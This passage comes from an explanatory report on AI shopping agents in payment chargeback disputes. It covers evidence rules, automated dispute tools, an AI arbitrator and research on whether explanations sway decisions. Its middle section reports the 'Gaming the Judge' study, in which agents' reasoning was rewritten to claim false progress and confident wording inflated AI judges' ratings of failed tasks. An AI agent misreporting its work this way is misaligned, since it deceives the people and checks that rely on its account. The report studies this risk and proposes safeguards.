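If the merchant contests a chargeback, its evidence has to meet strict format and size limits. Shopify accepts only PDF and image files, with fewer than 50 pages in each PDF and four megabytes in total, and tells merchants not to include video, audio or links. A one-megabyte log would fill more than 300 printed pages, so a person or program has to choose an extract, which gives the merchant a chance to leave out entries that hurt its case.

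The best public evidence on what persuades issuers comes from the payment processor Stripe. In *Analyzing the evidence that helps businesses win “product not received” disputes*, Strubel and Chandy compared win rates across one million disputes over 16 weeks. For physical goods, merchants that included confirmation of delivery had a win rate 27 percentage points higher than those that didn't. For digital goods, logs showing that the customer had used the product were associated with a 10-point higher win rate. Proof of a full refund through Stripe was associated with a 63-point increase, compared with six points for proof of a refund by other means, such as store credit.

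Strubel and Chandy suggest that issuers can act only on information they can verify, since a bank can see a card refund on the network but not a store credit. The figures are correlations, and merchants with good evidence probably also had better cases. Still, the pattern is discouraging for anyone hoping to win with an agent's explanation, which a bank usually cannot check.

Merchants can now sometimes learn how the bank judged their evidence. Since March 2026, all merchants using Shopify's payment service have been able to download issuer memos, in which the bank explains why it opened a chargeback or decided for the cardholder, according to Shopify's *Issuer memos now available for disputes* (2026). Banks don't supply a memo for every dispute. Memos on disputed purchases made by AI agents could show whether bank analysts mention the agents' explanations.

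A memo may be no more faithful than an agent's rationale. A bank that refunded the shopper to keep a customer would be unlikely to write that down. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) found something similar in an experiment with 199 US mock jurors. Jurors rarely changed their findings of fault after learning how the law would convert them into compensation, but those who did tended to justify the change with a new argument unrelated to the legal rule.

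### AI drafts, summaries and recommendations

Shopify's software now writes a defence for the merchant and adds it to the dispute response unless the merchant opts out. The feature was still optional in December 2025, according to Shopifreaks' *Shopify updates dispute evidence form with AI tools* (2025). Stripe's *Smart Disputes* describes a tool that assembles evidence for eligible disputes and submits it just before the deadline if the merchant does nothing. The merchant remains responsible for the accuracy of the evidence, even if nobody at the business has read it.

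Software also influences which disputes the bank has to decide. Stripe's tool rates each dispute's chance of success from one to five and contests those rated three or higher, according to Joist's *How can I use Stripe Smart Disputes to resolve disputes automatically?*. Shopify automatically accepts some chargebacks that the merchant has very little chance of winning. If these systems have processed few purchases made by AI agents, they could concede cases in which a good log would have helped.

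On the issuer's side, Visa announced a tool in April 2026 that summarises merchants' documents for bank analysts. Another tool uses predictive models to inform the analyst's decision. American Banker's *Visa, Mastercard accelerate AI tools for businesses* describes a third, built with the software company ServiceNow. This tool sorts disputes and makes recommendations using the customer's history and "consumer sentiment", but leaves the decision to a person.

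A sentence from the shopping agent could therefore pass through three more models before a person acts on it. Suppose the agent writes, "It was the best rated." The merchant's software might turn this into "the agent confirmed that the item had the highest rating", and the bank's software might shorten that to "rating verified". The analyst then sees what looks like a fact next to the delivery date, although nobody has checked the rating.

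Jonathan Razi, whose company Findustry AI sells automated dispute handling to merchants, expects AI to appear on both sides of the process. Interviewed in *Payments entrepreneur strikes again* (Dautner, 2026), he recommends that merchants submit identity check results, the receipt or confirmation page, and any record that the order stayed within the customer's limits. His list, like Chargeflow's advice, does not include a reasoning trace.

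### The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator

AI has a larger role in some private arbitration. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), which administers disputes outside court, launched an AI Arbitrator in November 2025 for construction cases with two parties and no live witnesses. It now handles commercial cases too, according to the AAA's *AI Arbitrator*. Both sides must agree to use it.

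The parties submit their claims and documents, and the AI summarises them for the parties to check. The AI then analyses the main issues and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator revises and issues. The parties can correct a bad summary, but they don't see the analysis or the draft award, so if the AI gave too much weight to an agent's explanation, only the arbitrator could catch the mistake before the final award.

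The AAA reports that cases using the tool finish 20% to 25% faster and cost at least 35% less. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports that the association expects to extend the tool to consumer law. Arbitration with the tool would suit a shopper's claim against an agent provider better than a chargeback does, because the provider would be a party to the arbitration and could produce its log.

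Shoppers might not welcome having a program decide their disputes. *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* describes an experiment in which participants rated a human judge's decision as procedurally fairer than a robot judge's in three kinds of case, including consumer retail arbitration. But in a study of 958 Dutch people, participants rated automated decisions as more useful than those of human experts in important judicial matters. Keeping a person in charge may satisfy both groups, provided that person doesn't just approve the program's draft.

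### Whether explanations improve people's judgment

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether explanations help people notice when an AI is wrong. Its 1,626 recruits worked on three tasks. Two involved judging whether a review was positive, and the third used questions from a law school admission test. An AI recommended each answer and showed how confident it was, and some participants also saw an explanation. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people.

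On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time. With an explanation added, the figure was 88%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations also brought no significant benefit on the other two tasks.

Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer. This raised accuracy when the AI was right but lowered it when the AI was wrong on beer reviews and the law school questions, so the two effects largely cancelled out. On book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could spot those mistakes themselves.

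That exception suggests that an agent's explanation might help a bank when an analyst can easily check it. An analyst with the logged search results can quickly see whether the $189 headphones had the highest rating. Without those results, the explanation mainly makes the purchase sound sensible. The law school questions were harder to check, and only 2% of the participants who answered them reported using explanations to test the AI's answer.

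The participants also had advantages that bank analysts lack. They learned after every question whether they were right, and they earned bonuses for accuracy. An analyst who wrongly believes an agent may never find out. But analysts have more experience with their task than people recruited online, so the effect could be larger or smaller for them.

Researchers have studied how jurors respond to evidence from algorithms more than how they respond to explanations from shopping agents. In *Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials* (2023), mock jurors received testimony about matching bullets, with or without an algorithm. They rated the evidence as highly reliable in every version, which left little room to measure any added persuasive effect from the algorithm.

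In the newer experiment, *Blaming the Machine*, participants divided fault among the victim, the company deploying an AI system, the user and the system itself. A third of them assigned some blame to the system. When the researchers explained that the system was not a legal person and could not bear fault, participants often shifted that blame to the victim and the user, even though they could still have assigned it to the company.

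In a chargeback, an AI agent's explanation that it made a mistake might help the shopper less than they expect, because the shopper chose to use the agent. Even if the analyst believes a statement such as "I missed the return condition", the loss still has to stay with the shopper or the merchant, because the agent's provider is not a party to the dispute.

### When one model grades another's account

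A written explanation could mislead a program that decides disputes, just as an agent's reasoning could mislead the AI judges that developers use to grade agents' work. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested whether such judges are misled, using 800 records of agents doing web tasks, including shopping and booking. The researchers kept every action and screenshot the same and had another model rewrite only the reasoning. Nine AI models then judged whether the agent had completed its task.

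In one case, a user wanted a hotel package in Beppu, Japan, starting on 30 March. The agent clicked 31 March, and the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, correctly marked the task as failed. After the reasoning was rewritten to say that the agent had selected 30 March and the system had confirmed the date, the same judge marked the task as a success, although the record still showed the click on 31 March.

Invented progress of this kind misled the judges most. With it, GPT-4o marked about 56% of failed tasks as successes, up 27 percentage points from about 29%. A bank using a judge with those error rates would wrongly clear about 56 of every 100 purchases in which the agent had made a mistake, instead of 29. More confident wording without new claims raised the judges' error rates by 5 to 10 points.

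These figures come from deliberate manipulation of models from 2024 and 2025, so they don't measure how often current judges would misread ordinary traces. But a trace can have a similar effect without being forged. In a smaller test, the researchers told a web agent to use confident language and treat problems as minor. Its real success rate hardly changed, but two AI judges overestimated it by about 20 and 23 percentage points.

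A bank could stop its program from reading the reasoning, but without the original reasoning, the judges recognised fewer of the tasks that agents had completed. For o4-mini, the drop was about 13 points. In a dispute, this mistake would hurt merchants, because the program would reverse sales in which the agent had followed its instructions.

The University of Turku's *AI models show promise in evaluating complex forensic evidence in legal contexts* (2025) reports that language models given specialist forensic knowledge could critically assess a firearms examiner's testimony. Giving a dispute program the measured reliability of each kind of record, including how often a given agent's traces leave out what influenced the agent, may similarly help it assess explanations.

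### Letters, replies and photographs

Shoppers and merchants also submit AI-written reasons in disputes. A shopper can ask a chatbot for a complaint that sounds like a lawyer's, and Shopify gives every merchant a drafted reply. Good writing is therefore no longer much evidence that someone took trouble over a claim, and an analyst who rewards it may favour whoever used the better model.

The remedy is for the analyst to separate argument from evidence. "The merchant misled a vulnerable customer who relied on clear instructions" is an argument, while "I asked for a returnable pair on 2 December" is a factual claim. The shopper's word is some evidence for that claim, but the message in the app is much better evidence. If the analyst deletes the argument from both sides' letters, only one message, one product page and a receipt may remain.

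A fabricated photograph is more dangerous than a fluent letter because a photograph looks like evidence. A shopper who regrets buying the final-sale headphones could use an image generator to add a crack to them in a photo, then claim they arrived damaged. The merchant could fabricate a photo of an intact pair in its packaging. Compressing a photo or converting it to a PDF can also remove the metadata about when and how it was taken.

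Courts already have to deal with fake AI-generated evidence. *AI-Generated Evidence is a Threat to Public Trust in the Courts* (Heaton, Cleary and Navin, 2026) discusses *Mendones*, a California case in which a party submitted a deepfake video. The court caught the fake because it was made with outdated technology, and Heaton, Cleary and Navin expect later fakes to be harder to spot. They also worry that people will dismiss real evidence as AI-generated, which could hurt a shopper whose headphones really did arrive broken.

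A tired analyst checking a photo for odd shadows is unlikely to prevent either mistake. Asking the shopper to return the headphones is usually better, because inspecting them will show whether the crack is real. If return postage costs $10, that is reasonable for a $189 purchase but not for a $12 cable. For the cable, the bank may do better to look for repeated claims by the same customer, but Escalent found that 20% of financial institutions don't track how many transactions each customer disputes.

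### Safeguards for reading an explanation

The simplest safeguard is for the analyst to write down a provisional decision, based on the mandate, the receipt and the shopper's original message, before reading the agent's explanation. The explanation could then change the decision only if it pointed to something the analyst could check.

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, participants read witness testimony and judged how likely defendants were to be guilty, with advice from a supposed AI system. Incorrect advice made their judgments less accurate, particularly when they received it before making a judgment of their own. The experiment used criminal cases and advice about the verdict, but a bank could easily run the same test with agents' explanations.

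*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) found that AI models playing jurors tended to stick with their early impressions, and that defendants' emotional statements could hurt as well as help them. Human analysts may behave differently, since *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror* (Harrington and Stillwell, 2026) found that leading models failed to reproduce how real jurors read evidence. The risk of a lasting first impression is still a good reason to include the shopper's message at the first stage. If the mandate left out "returnable", an analyst who saw only the mandate and receipt would at first favor the merchant, and might still do so after reading the message.

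A bank could also label each rationale as unverified. *Gaming the Judge* tested a similar warning by telling AI judges not to trust the agent's reasoning. The table shows how much more often each judge passed failed tasks when the agent's reasoning included made-up progress.

| AI judge | Increase without the warning | Increase with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 7.5 points | 3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.5 points | 3 points |
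| GPT-4o | 27 points | 18 points |
| Pixtral 12B | 36 points | 32 points |

The warning helped every judge in the table but also made them stricter, so they rejected more real successes. People may react the same way. Thomson Reuters quotes the legal scholar Maura Grossman, who worries that overdone warnings could make jurors "question all evidence, even legitimate evidence". A specific label, such as "The agent wrote this after the complaint, and nobody has compared it with the log", should cause less unwarranted doubt than a general warning about AI. Banks would need to test that on their own analysts.

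The most promising safeguard is to cite a log entry for each claim in an explanation. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* reports that the tool already drafts awards with citations to the record, although the benefits it reports are in speed and cost, not accuracy. For the headphones, the citations might look like this:

| Agent's claim | Entry it could cite | What the entry can establish |
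|---|---|---|
| "It was under $200" | The order | The price was $189 |
| "It was the best rated" | The search results | Whether any other pair on the page had a higher rating |
| "I checked the return terms" | The product page | The software received a page marked "final sale" |
| "I chose it because of its rating" | None | Nothing about the cause of the choice |

Ordinary software can check that a cited entry exists and contains any words the agent quotes, but it can't reliably tell whether the entry supports the claim. For example, the agent's claim "I checked the return terms" cites a real page, but that page shows that the pair didn't meet the shopper's condition. The analyst therefore has to open each cited entry, which takes about a minute for an explanation with three claims but far too long for one with thirty.
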